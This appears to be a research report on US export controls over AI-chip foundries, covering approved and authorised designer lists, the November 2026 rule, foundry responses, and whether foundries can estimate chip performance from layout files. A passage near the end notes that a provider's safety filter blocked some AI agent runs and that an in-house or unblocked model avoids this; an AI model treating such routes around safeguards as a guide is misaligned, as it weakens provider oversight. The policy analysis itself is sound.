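| Main business | Approved designers |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators and large data centres | Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, Intel, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla |
| Chips for phones, cars, electronics and industry | Analog Devices, Apple, Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi Group, NXP, Qualcomm, Realtek, Sony, Texas Instruments |
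| Computers, networks, memory and storage | Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Micron, Nokia, Western Digital |
| Aerospace and defence | BAE Systems, Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris, Raytheon |
| Payments | Block |

The list covers the designers of nearly all American accelerators, but many of the companies on it have never sold one. Block, for example, designs chips for bitcoin mining.

Seven of the 33 approved designers have their headquarters outside the United States: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. None is South Korean. Samsung designs phone processors and is an approved packaging company, but it is not on the designer list. Groq and Anthropic are also missing. The Mitsubishi entry is hard to apply because the Mitsubishi Group is a family of separate companies with a shared name and history, and a foundry can't tell from the list which of them may sign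 an attestation.

In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that a longer application period would bring 20 more approved designers, but the rule that extended the period added none to the list. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from November, named five companies on the list, all among the original 33. It is unclear whether BIS has approved any other designers since the first list.

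### Joining and leaving the list

A designer applies as a packaging company does, by emailing BIS a request for an advisory opinion with details of its owners and record-keeping. The same ban applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

The January 2025 rule is inconsistent about who else may apply. One passage describes applicants as designers that plan to make at least one 3A090.a chip. Another accepts any company that has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. The difference matters to a company that designs only phone or television chips, because it has no plans for a 3A090.a product but may need approved status for a foundry to accept its datasheet.

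The End-User Review Committee, made up of representatives from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, makes the decision. It follows the procedure that BIS created for "validated end-users", foreign companies that can receive certain American goods without individual licences. That procedure requires a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one.

For the first list, the committee considered:

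- the company's export-licensing history and compliance record
- any damaging information, such as doubts about who owns it
- whether it had bought advanced chips over a long period
- its ability to prevent diversion and misuse of computing power
- where it has its headquarters and main operations
- the volume and nature of its trade in chips

The committee can also consider an applicant's relationships with American and foreign companies, and whether officials should visit its site first. Established companies have an advantage over start-ups because they have longer buying histories.

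BIS considers the same factors when removing a designer from the list. It can also take smaller steps, such as requiring reports about an approved designer if its licensing or trade data raise concerns. Removal is a realistic threat for most companies on the list, since BIS withdrew validated end-user status from TSMC's, Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China in 2025. It is much less realistic for Nvidia or Apple, whose orders take up a large share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity.

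### Authorised designers and the foundry's reports

BIS expected that vetting every reputable designer would take time, so the 2025 rule let many of them start work before they were vetted. An authorised designer must come from Taiwan or a country in US country group A:1 or A:5, which contain mostly allies and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It can't have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

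BIS describes the first condition in two ways. One passage requires the designer to be headquartered in an eligible country, while another seems to require only that it be located there. A Dutch subsidiary of a Malaysian company would meet the condition only under the second passage.

The foundry completes a customer-vetting form for each authorised designer. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the transaction appears on the US government's lists of restricted parties, and whether there are common signs of diversion. BIS's examples are a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a customer that pays too much. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag, and the foundry must investigate before it continues.

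Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the completed form, the designer's contact details and a description of the 3A090.a chips it sold to that designer, with product names, model numbers if known, and quantities. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, and those companies deal with many more designers and packaging companies.

| Quarter ends | Report due |
|---|---|
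| 31 January | 28 February |
| 30 April | 31 May |
| 31 July | 31 August |
| 31 October | 30 November |

BIS can therefore learn of a shipment up to four months after it happens. If TSMC had made 2.9 million dies for Sophgo at an even pace through 2023 and 2024, it would have made about 480,000 in four months. The reports would have helped BIS stop later orders, but not the first ones. BIS excludes Sophgo itself from authorised status, but a shell company in an eligible country might qualify.

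The reports may also leave out the chips that most need checking. They cover chips "specified or presumed to be specified" in 3A090.a. If an authorised designer understates a chip's performance, the presumption no longer applies, and the foundry could conclude that it does not have to report the chip. BIS could fix this by asking foundries to report every advanced logic chip they make for an authorised designer, along with the performance the designer stated.

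### The December 2026 deadline

At first, a designer that met the conditions did not need to apply. From 13 April 2026, it was supposed to be authorised only if it had also applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after its application. A week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the start date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. Its summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no further change.

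The law firm ArentFox Schiff reads the limit as 180 days from the day a company applies. On that reading, a designer still waiting for a decision would lose its status on these dates:

| Application sent | Authorised status ends |
|---|---|
| Never | 31 December 2026 |
| 1 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| 1 September 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | 29 June 2027 |

Applying in June gives a company no advantage over never applying, because its 180 days run out in November, before the new condition takes effect. Companies therefore benefit from waiting until the last day to apply. BIS's summary of the April change can be read more generously, as giving every pending applicant 180 days from the deadline. The summary also says that BIS must receive applications by 31 December, but the rule's text seems to let a company founded in 2027 apply and become authorised after that date.

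BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions as well as the 20 additional approvals. If both figures describe the same group of applicants, BIS expects to approve about a quarter of them. Some requests could come from packaging companies or remain undecided for a long time, so the true approval rate may be higher.

A slow committee could do as much harm as a refusal. If the committee has not decided within 180 days, a designer has to rely on a packaging route or on its foundry obtaining licences, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the designer.

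### Approval covers the company, not its designs

The committee's criteria concern a company's history, owners, location and trade, and none of them requires anyone to examine a layout file. Once BIS has approved a designer, the foundry can accept its statements about later chips, including chips that did not exist when the committee voted. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes the same division of work, in which BIS decides which companies present a low risk of diversion and the designer attests that its chips are below the threshold.

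BIS deliberately looked for companies likely to report performance accurately, rather than relying on foundries to analyse design files. It argued that designers in the eligible countries "will generally have a lower likelihood of misrepresenting the technical specifications" of their products. This is a judgement about incentives, and BIS does not test it for each chip.

Approval can reduce the information BIS receives, because a foundry no longer has to send quarterly reports about an authorised designer once that designer is approved. In the same rule, BIS writes that foundries must carry on "continuous technical and KYC [know your customer] due diligence" on both authorised and approved designers and report the results. BIS does not explain there how a foundry should do the technical part if its contract forbids it to analyse the customer's files.

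Trusting a designer's own attestation works well for a company like Nvidia, which has to publish its chips' speed to sell them and has thousands of buyers who then measure it. If Nvidia attested to a much lower figure to TSMC, anyone could notice. A designer with one private customer faces no such check, and Sophgo appears to have been in that position.

Design services create another gap. Broadcom and Marvell turn other companies' ideas into finished layouts, as Broadcom does for Google's TPUs. Google is on the approved list, but a future client might not be. A foundry that checked only Broadcom's approval could accept a chip for a client BIS had never vetted, so it also has to ask who will own the finished product.

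The 2025 rule also uses the designer list to limit the licence exception for manufacturing 3A090.a chips to products from approved or authorised designers. Losing approved status would therefore interrupt production for a designer of real accelerators, even if all its performance figures were correct.

### Was the rule in force?

The presumption matters only where a 3A090.a chip needs a licence. In January 2025 that was almost everywhere, because BIS had designed the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule that May, foundries had to work out how much of the foundry rule still mattered.

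Suppose that a designer in Singapore, secretly working for a Chinese company, had dies made in Taiwan and sent to a packaging company in Malaysia. Under the worldwide requirement, the foundry needed a licence unless someone removed the presumption that the dies were powerful AI chips. Under the older rules from 2023, the foundry could ship the dies without a licence even if the presumption stood, as long as it did not know about the Chinese company, because neither Singapore nor Malaysia was on the list of destinations. The older rules still required a licence for an openly Chinese designer, so the presumption still had an effect in that case.

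The doubt therefore most affected disguised customers, the kind the rule was written to stop. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity, from May 2025 on, about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid. Senator Warren's letter to BIS in the summer of 2026 arose from this uncertainty. In his August letter, Representative Moolenaar said he believed the foundries had kept following the rule, which suggests that it still had practical effect after its legal status became uncertain.

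BIS never withdrew the foundry rule, and its decision in April 2026 to extend the designers' deadline implies that it still considered the rule in force. But the extension does not show that BIS was enforcing the licence requirement, and the April notice did not address enforcement.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Trump administration officials also disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap for BIS to close with its May 2026 clarification about subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The clarification covered companies with a known Chinese parent, but did not settle what a foundry should do about an unknown designer in Singapore.

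### The rule from 19 November 2026

BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the older one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS uses the three D groups for national security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. In the Singapore example, the shipment to Malaysia now needs a licence unless one of the ways to overcome the presumption applies.

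BIS also closed two of those routes. In its summary of the rule, RIN 0694-AK50, BIS applies the change to designers "located in destinations which face a license requirement for SI chips". The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that the change covers a designer if either the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in D:1, D:4, D:5 or one of the five added countries. Morrison Foerster likewise writes that the restriction depends on the designer's location or its parent's headquarters.

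These designers can now remove the presumption only through the route for approved and authorised designers. A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer removes it.

| Unlisted designer | Packaging routes | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| German company with no foreign parent | Open | Its own attestation, while it is authorised |
| Singaporean or Vietnamese company | Closed | Approved status, or licences |
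| Singapore subsidiary of an American company | Closed | Deliveries to it in Singapore may not need a licence if the exporter reports them |
| Chinese company | Closed | Licences only |
| Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | Closed | Licences only |

D:1 includes Vietnam, and D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the change reaches well beyond China. Israel is a harder case. It is in D:4, but it was exempt from the 2023 licence requirement because it also belonged to a friendlier country group. If BIS restored that exemption along with the requirement, Israel's many chip start-ups can still use the packaging routes.

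The scope can also grow without a new foundry rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the destination list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS ties the closed routes to that list, so adding a country would probably close them to its designers. BIS has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their standing in the export-control system.

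The November rule may have made the presumption less important for a German designer. If the designer's chips stay in countries with no licence requirement, the foundry can presume that they fall under 3A090.a and still ship them without a licence. The presumption still matters when the chips go to a packaging company in Malaysia or a customer in Brazil.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. A leading-edge wafer takes months to make, so foundries were still filling orders they had accepted under the old rules. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, which would not cover unfinished wafers.

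TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Straits Times, which carried the report, adds that Chinese designers can generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Even on those processes, TSMC will not accept designs that use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging. The presumption does not normally apply to chips from those older processes, so TSMC seems to be more cautious than the presumption requires.

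TSMC also told staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips will be shipped. The checks cover orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Asking about major shareholders goes further than asking about the ultimate parent. A Taiwanese designer with a 30% Chinese shareholder could pass the legal test, but TSMC would now have reason to ask more questions.

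TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the rules. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it reviewed its compliance. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had suspended some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises that report and names two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung held back only some of their chips, and nobody outside the companies knows how many.

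Some Chinese companies had evidently been using the old routes. 박 writes that they got independent packaging and testing companies to confirm that their chips were not controlled, then received the chips without a licence. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify how. A 7-nanometre chip with half the size and performance of an Nvidia A100 could still meet the transistor limit, so these orders could have included useful AI processors.

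### Phones, televisions and cars

The change affects many chips that nobody would use to train an AI model. Faisal describes the lost exemption as covering chips with non-AI uses, such as phone processors, but a Chinese phone chip previously qualified because it had few enough transistors. Now it needs a licence even if the foundry knows exactly how many transistors it has.

According to Sputnik's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the Financial Times report, TSMC makes processors for phones sold by Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Most of these companies' phones use chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, which are approved designers and can still attest to their own products. The restrictions mainly affect chips that Chinese phone makers design themselves, such as Xiaomi's XRING O1. TSMC makes that chip on a 3-nanometre process, and its 19 billion transistors would have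 put it well within the old transistor limit.

Morales adds television and car chips to the list and points out that the affected 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old. A driver-assistance chip shows how far the rule now reaches. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer, advertises 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its Journey 5, a 16-nanometre chip made at TSMC. That gives a TPP of

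128 × 8 = 1,024

which is below every threshold in 3A090, whatever the chip's size or purpose. Yet a foundry now has to treat a chip like this as a data-centre accelerator unless BIS grants a licence.

An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected BIS to license ordinary phone chips, but warned that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers plan launches around delivery dates, so a licence can arrive too late even if it is approved. Carmakers have longer product cycles, but they also take longer to qualify a replacement chip.

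### The arguments for and against the change

BIS argues that the new rule gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries elsewhere. Officials can use a licence application to review the customer before the chip is made, whereas they saw a packaging company's attestation only if they later asked for it. ETNews gives the more specific reason that Chinese investors could set up a company in South-East Asia, split a design into dies below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

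This is a reasonable concern because the transistor count could miss powerful chips. The packaging routes also did not depend on who the designer was, so a company barred from authorised status could still use them. But BIS has not published evidence of how often anyone abused these routes. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The release deals only with remote access to data centres and does not mention foundries.

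Foundries have avoided criticising the rule in public, but they and the companies that package the chips lose orders because of it. Six South Korean companies are on the approved packaging list: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reports concern that the rule will hurt these companies because smaller designers used their attestations to get chips out quickly. Their listing is now worth much less because they can vouch only for designers from the countries that BIS worries about least.

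Designers in Singapore and Malaysia can complain that BIS treats them with suspicion because of where they are based. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese funding has to seek approval from a committee that values a long record of buying advanced chips, while a similar German start-up can, for now, attest to its own performance figures. China objects more broadly and, according to a Straits Times headline, has warned of retaliation.

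Chinese designers cut off from TSMC can turn to SMIC for many of the affected products, which is also a practical problem for the United States. SMIC has little spare capacity, which will slow the move, but the extra orders would give it more money and experience. Foundries that follow US law would see fewer Chinese designs.

Closing the packaging routes may also push dishonest buyers to seek authorised status. A shell company that can no longer use Singapore could register in Taiwan or Europe, hide its owner and attest to its chips' performance without any transistor count. Until 31 December 2026 it does not have to apply to BIS. After that it will, and the committee's investigation of its owners will matter much more. TSMC's new checks on shareholders and intermediaries should catch some of these companies in the meantime.

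BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The simplest way to limit the harm would be to exempt chips that perform far below the thresholds, such as the Journey 5. Someone other than the designer would have to confirm the performance, and the foundry is the only other party that has the layout file before manufacture begins.

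## What a foundry can learn from a customer's design

The layout file that a foundry receives at tape-out lists the polygons on each layer of the chip and their positions. These show where the transistors and wires are and where small vertical connections join one layer to the next. The designer doesn't send the source code for the chip's design, its firmware or any statement of its purpose.

*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents understand hardware they did not design, describes chip design as a series of steps that each discard information. When software turns the engineers' code into logic gates, it drops the names of signals and the grouping of single bits into numbers. When it lays out the gates, it turns the list of connections between them into geometry, so an instruction to multiply two numbers ends up as thousands of unlabelled shapes.

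The file a customer sends to the foundry keeps some of the design's structure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* lists hierarchy among the file's contents, so the file can define a block once and then give the position of every copy. Blocks may also keep the names engineers gave them, unless the designer replaces these with meaningless ones.

### What happens to the file

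The foundry first runs design-rule checks, in which its software compares the shapes in the design with the limits of the process, such as the narrowest wire it can print and the smallest gap it allows between neighbouring shapes. The designer has normally run the same checks already. They show whether the factory can make the chip, but a chip that computes incorrectly can still pass.

Many designers license ready-made memories and high-speed connections from other companies. The supplier often gives the designer only an outline with the connection points, and the foundry inserts the full layout at tape-out, so it knows which of these blocks the chip contains. Some suppliers also put text tags in their blocks, and foundries scan for the tags so that the suppliers can collect royalties. Foundries therefore already search customers' files for particular contents, but only for labelled ones.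 Big designers such as Nvidia draw many of their own blocks, which don't carry these labels.

To prepare the masks, software adjusts the shapes to counter optical distortion, adds filler to keep each layer even, and divides the patterns among the masks. It processes every shape on the die, but nobody needs to know what the circuit does.

After manufacture, the foundry checks whether the process worked by measuring small test structures that it placed between the dies. The customer usually writes the program that tests the dies themselves, and may have another company run it. Most of the program consists of long strings of signals that design software generates to find broken gates. Whoever runs it learns which dies passed and perhaps how fast they ran, but little about what the dies are for.

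### Certain, partly known and unknown

The following table sorts the facts that matter to a regulator by how well a foundry can know them before it ships the wafers.

| Fact about the chip | How well the foundry can know it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Process node and die area | Certain | The foundry runs the process and prints the die |
| Memory arrays | Recognisable | One tiny cell, often the foundry's own design, repeats millions of times |
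| HBM interface | Recognisable | Dense, regular connections run along the edge of the die |
| Large compute blocks | Recognisable | The same pattern appears dozens or hundreds of times |
| Clock speed | Partly known | The circuit sets a ceiling, but the designer chooses the speed |
| Number formats | Partly known | The size of the multipliers gives a strong hint |
| Final package | Partly known | Certain only if the foundry does the packaging |
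| Fuse settings | Unknown | The test program sets them after manufacture |
| Firmware and end use | Unknown | Neither is in the layout |

A foundry can only partly determine a chip's clock speed from its design. In each clock cycle, a signal must get through the slowest chain of gates, and the foundry has delay figures for its own cells, so it could calculate a maximum speed. The designer may then run the chip more slowly to save power. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) describes how an outsider can do this kind of analysis by photographing a chip layer by layer, rebuilding the layout and the list of gates, tracing the network that distributes the clock signal, and using timing analysis to infer what the designers intended. A foundry could skip the photography because it has the original layout.

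The size of a chip's arithmetic circuits depends on the number formats they support. A multiplier for standard 16-bit floating-point numbers contains an 11-by-11-bit multiplier and adds 5-bit exponents. A multiplier for bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI, contains an 8-by-8-bit multiplier and adds 8-bit exponents. An engineer who finds these circuits in the design can tell the two formats apart, but can't be sure that the finished product will offer every format its circuits support.

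Comparing a new layout file with those it already holds can help a foundry spot a hidden developer, and might have done so with Sophgo's orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) had already advised foundries to consider making this comparison, and to treat a match with a design from a company on the Entity List as a red flag.

Comparing shapes works if the customer resubmits an old layout with few changes. If engineers have redrawn the design for another process, almost every shape will differ, and the foundry would have to compare the circuits instead.

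### Estimating computing power from the layout

A foundry could estimate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, by counting the arithmetic units in the layout and assuming how often each one finishes an operation. The H100 is a useful test of this method because its actual TPP is public.

The die has 144 large identical blocks, each with four matrix units. Suppose the foundry's engineers correctly work out that each matrix unit can start 512 multiply-accumulate operations on 16-bit numbers in every clock cycle. The whole die can then start

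144 × 4 × 512 = 294,912 operations per cycle

At an assumed 1.83 billion cycles per second, that is about 539.7 trillion operations per second, or 539.7 MacTOPS. The estimate is

TPP = 2 × 539.7 × 16 ≈ 17,270

The true figure is 15,824, so the estimate is 9% too high. Almost all of the error comes from the 12 blocks that Nvidia disables in the main version. But the engineers had to make good assumptions to get this close, and each row below changes one of them.

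| Changed assumption | Estimated TPP |
|---|---|
| None | 17,270 |
| 132 blocks work instead of 144 | 15,830 |
| The clock runs at 1.2 GHz | 11,320 |
| The clock runs at 2.5 GHz | 23,590 |
| Each unit needs two cycles per operation | 8,635 |
| Each unit handles only 8-bit numbers | 8,635 |
| Each unit can do two 8-bit operations instead of one 16-bit operation | 17,270 |
| Each unit can do four 8-bit operations instead of one 16-bit operation | 34,540 |

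Every result is above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. A single wrong assumption doesn't change the answer for a chip this powerful, but several together can. With a 1.2 GHz clock, two cycles per operation and 8-bit numbers only, the estimate falls to about 2,830, which would put the chip in the weaker category 3A090.b. A foundry that took these assumptions from a dishonest customer could therefore clear an H100. With a 2.5 GHz clock and four 8-bit operations per unit, the estimate rises to about 47,190.

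The estimate is least useful near a threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the RTX 4090 D, its version for China, contain the same die. The die has 144 blocks, each with four matrix units that can start 128 operations per cycle. Nvidia enables 128 blocks in the first card and 114 in the second, and lists a maximum clock speed of 2.52 GHz for both.

| Working blocks | Product | TPP |
|---|---|---|
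| 144 | None, the full layout | 5,945 |
| 128 | RTX 4090 | 5,285 |
| 114 | RTX 4090 D | 4,707 |

The limit for gaming chips is also 4,800, so 3A090.a covers one card but not the other. No analysis of the layout could tell them apart, because the difference is in the fuses.

A cautious foundry could estimate a die's performance by assuming that every block works, that each unit finishes an operation every cycle, and that the clock runs as fast as the circuit allows. An estimate below the threshold would be good evidence that a single die is outside the category. Chips like the RTX 4090 D would fail this test, so even honest designers would have to show how they limit the product.

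Even the cautious method can underestimate TPP if the engineers fail to recognise some of the arithmetic circuits. Some experimental chips multiply numbers inside their memory arrays, for example, and an engineer could mistake those circuits for ordinary storage. The method also covers only one die, and a package with two H100 dies would have twice the TPP of a single die.

### Research on recognising circuits

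The calculation assumed that someone can find 512 multiply-accumulate units in an unlabelled layout. Researchers divide this task into recovering the netlist, which is the list of gates and the wires between them, and then working out what groups of gates do.

Recovering a netlist, the list of a circuit's components and connections, from a customer's layout is easy for a foundry, and Zhou and colleagues call this step mechanical. The foundry has the exact shapes and often supplied the cells. Outsiders have to strip a chip and photograph each layer, and their published work lags far behind the factories. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, found only four that dealt with transistors of the 22-nanometre generation or newer, and none on the gate-all-around transistors that foundries use at 2 nanometres. In one of Zhou and colleagues'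 tests, AI agents looked for eight faults planted in a small circuit of 2,072 cells. They succeeded in two of four valid runs from a layout without names and in three of five from a netlist. The layout runs took a median of 37 minutes, against 25 for the netlist runs, because the agents first had to write their own extraction tools. With so few runs, the test could only have detected a large difference in success.

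The second part is harder. Older methods look for gates that share control signals, since these often belong to the same number, or compare pieces of the netlist with a library of known circuits. Karadağ and colleagues object that many of these methods assume a netlist without errors, which outsiders rarely have. That objection hardly applies to a foundry, but their others do, including that some researchers test only netlists that preserve the boundaries between blocks, whereas software merges logic across those boundaries in commercial chips. They also found that only 18 of the papers they reviewed had working tools and results they could test, and they reproduced the key results of seven.

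AI models have quickly made it easier to recover a design from its layout. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small accelerator for softmax, a function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. In under ten minutes, it produced working design code that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The circuit had about 1,900 gates, and the researchers had laid it out with an academic 7-nanometre design kit.

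*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) used cheaper models on netlists without names. The system cuts the netlist into pieces, has agents rewrite each piece as readable code, and uses a formal checker to prove that the code behaves the same as the gates. A plain copy of the gates would pass this proof, so a recovery counted as a success only if the code also removed more than 60% of the basic logical operators. The system succeeded for 17 of 21 pairings of an AI model with a circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit it recovered had 4,909 gates, though an earlier version recovered a processor of 20,794 gates in one of two runs. The system failed all three times on an encryption circuit of 3,375 gates, so size was not the only obstacle.

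A chip's TPP depends on its arithmetic circuits. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) recovered exact expressions for all 30 arithmetic netlists from a 2022 design contest. One of them sums 13 products, the same type of calculation a matrix unit does. The system also identified number formats, including bfloat16, but only from complete truth tables, which list the output for every possible input. The largest tables had 16 input bits, or 65,536 rows, which is enough for a multiplier of two 8-bit numbers. A multiplier of two 16-bit numbers has 32 input bits, or about 4.3 billion rows, so the method would need to change before it could identify the H100's 16-bit units.

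All these circuits are tiny compared with an accelerator. At roughly four transistors per gate, the 20,794-gate processor has about 83,000 transistors, while the H100 has about 80 billion, nearly a million times as many. Some methods handle larger netlists. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) reports finding state registers, which track the step a controller has reached, in netlists of millions of gates. But state registers show how a circuit is controlled, and estimating TPP requires identifying the arithmetic circuits.

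The gap in size makes the task look harder than it is, because an accelerator is so repetitive. To estimate TPP, a foundry needs to understand one matrix unit and count the copies. A single multiply-accumulate unit probably has a few thousand gates at most, which is within the range of the published tests. The hard part is finding where each unit begins and ends after design software has merged its logic with its neighbours'. Finding these boundaries matters a great deal, because when Efe and colleagues cut netlists into pieces of similar size by other methods, none of their runs recovered the design. No published test has covered the whole task on a commercial accelerator.

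A designer who expects an inspection can try to hide the circuit. Rearranging the gates without changing what they do gave little protection in tests by Efe and colleagues, whose system still recovered the design in 35 of 39 runs. Logic locking, which adds gates that make the chip malfunction until someone loads a secret key after manufacture, works better. The researchers recovered only the locked version of the design. GPT-6.1 guessed the right key in 69 of 120 attempts on six locks, but nobody could confirm which guesses were right without a working chip. Honest designers also use locking to stop a factory from selling extra copies, so an inspection rule would need to say whether a designer must hand over the key.

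### The promise of secrecy

Foundries have a commercial reason not to analyse their customers' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2025 rule that contracts might bar foundries from analysing design files, but it did not claim that all contracts do. Foundry contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check how common such bans are.

Nvidia, AMD and Google compete with one another, and all three send their chip layouts to TSMC. Each layout holds the result of years of work, so each customer needs to trust that nobody at TSMC will study it or mention it to a rival. TSMC is easier to trust because it sells no chips of its own design. Samsung and Intel design their own chips, so some of their foundry customers are also their competitors. A duty to inspect designs would probably reduce customers' trust in Samsung and Intel more than in TSMC, even though Samsung and Intel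 most need new customers.

Inspection would also create new material to steal. A layout is hard to read, but an inspector's notes, or design code recovered by an AI agent, would show how the chip works. Customers fear the tools that would help a foundry enforce a rule, because a foundry that understands a design could copy it or secretly alter it. Efe and colleagues include foundries among the possible attackers in their study for this reason.

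A foundry also has a legal reason to be cautious about inspecting customers' designs. Under US export law, a company that has examined a design and found signs of a powerful accelerator can no longer claim it relied on the customer's datasheet. A foundry that doesn't inspect avoids that risk, unless it is ignoring warning signs. If inspection were voluntary, the most careful foundry would take on the most liability and might lose customers to a less careful one, so a duty to inspect would have to apply to TSMC, Samsung and Intel together.

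Customers can't always give permission by themselves. The layout contains licensed blocks whose owners have their own secrecy agreements, and it follows the foundry's process rules, which the foundry guards as closely as customers guard their designs.

Regulators could limit what inspection reveals in several ways:

- The foundry could set up a separate team that has no contact with sales staff or with engineers who work for other customers. This is the simplest change, but customers would still have to trust the foundry to keep the team separate.
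- An outside laboratory could examine the file and report only a conclusion. Customers who distrust Samsung or Intel might prefer this. The laboratory would need access to the foundry's process secrets as well as the customer's design, and it would become an attractive target for spies.
- The foundry could add a program to the checks it already runs on every layout. The program would count memory cells, HBM interfaces and repeated blocks, and give its operator only those numbers. No person would have to read the design unless the numbers contradicted the customer's statement.

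The last option is the least intrusive and suits the facts that foundries can recognise most reliably. It would not settle disputes about clock speed or number formats, so some files would still need a human inspector. In those cases, the designer could give the laboratory the chip's netlist. Standard software can check whether a netlist matches a layout, which is much easier than recovering a design from shapes alone.

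AI agents that run on another company's computers raise a further confidentiality problem, since few customers would let a foundry upload their layouts to an AI provider. The provider may also block the work. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the provider's safety filter stopped 7 of 44 runs in which GPT-6.1 was looking for planted faults. Running a model inside the foundry would avoid both problems, though it might mean using a weaker one. DeepSeek's model was never blocked, but it passed fewer of the fault-finding tests.

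Inspection would not have to delay production much, because an inspector could examine the design file during the months of manufacture. The foundry could hold the finished wafers if the inspector was not satisfied. The customer would then risk losing the cost of the masks and wafers, which gives it a reason to describe the chip accurately at the start.

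## Testing whether a governance feature is present and works

A foundry that counts an accelerator's matrix units can estimate its TPP, but the count doesn't show whether the chip will answer a location ping. Finding the right circuits isn't enough either, because a feature can be present and still have no effect. A tester has to answer three separate questions:

- **Presence:** are the feature's circuits in the layout?
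- **Dependence:** does the rest of the chip depend on them?
- **Activation:** is the feature still switched on after the sale?

| | Foundry | Designer | Outside laboratory | Regulator in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes, if the feature is a standard block | Yes | Yes, from the layout or by opening a chip | No |
| Dependence | Partly, by tracing connections | Yes | Yes, with the source code and finished chips | Only from how the chip behaves |
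| Activation | No | Partly, through updates and online checks | Only for the chips it tests, on the day it tests them | Yes, by contacting chips or visiting sites |

The designer knows the most, but a government only needs a test where it doesn't want to rely on the designer's word.

### Is the circuit in the layout?

Presence is easiest to check when the feature is a standard block, meaning a finished piece of layout that every designer copies into its chip unchanged. Such a block could hold the chip's key and sign its replies to pings. The foundry would keep a reference copy and run a comparison when the customer's layout file arrives:

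1. Software finds the block by its name or by a text tag, as foundries already do for licensed blocks.
2. It turns the reference copy to match. A block can sit in eight orientations, which are four rotations and their mirror images.
3. On each layer, it marks every area that one copy covers and the other does not.

If R is the area that the reference covers on a layer and C is the area that the customer's copy covers, the marked area is

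D = (R outside C) + (C outside R)

and the block is an exact copy only if D is zero on every layer. The foundry has to compare the files before it adds filler and corrects for optical distortion, since both change the shapes. It also has to ignore upper layers where the designer runs its own wires over the block. The software never looks outside the block, so this check avoids most of the confidentiality problems of analysing a customer's design.

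The foundry could also insert the block itself at tape-out, as it does with many licensed memories.

Either method needs a separate version of the block for each process, because layouts don't carry over. If a rule covered two processes each at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, someone would have to draw, manufacture and test six versions, then repeat the work for the next generation. A flaw in a shared block would also affect every designer's chips, although more experts would probably examine a shared block than a private one.

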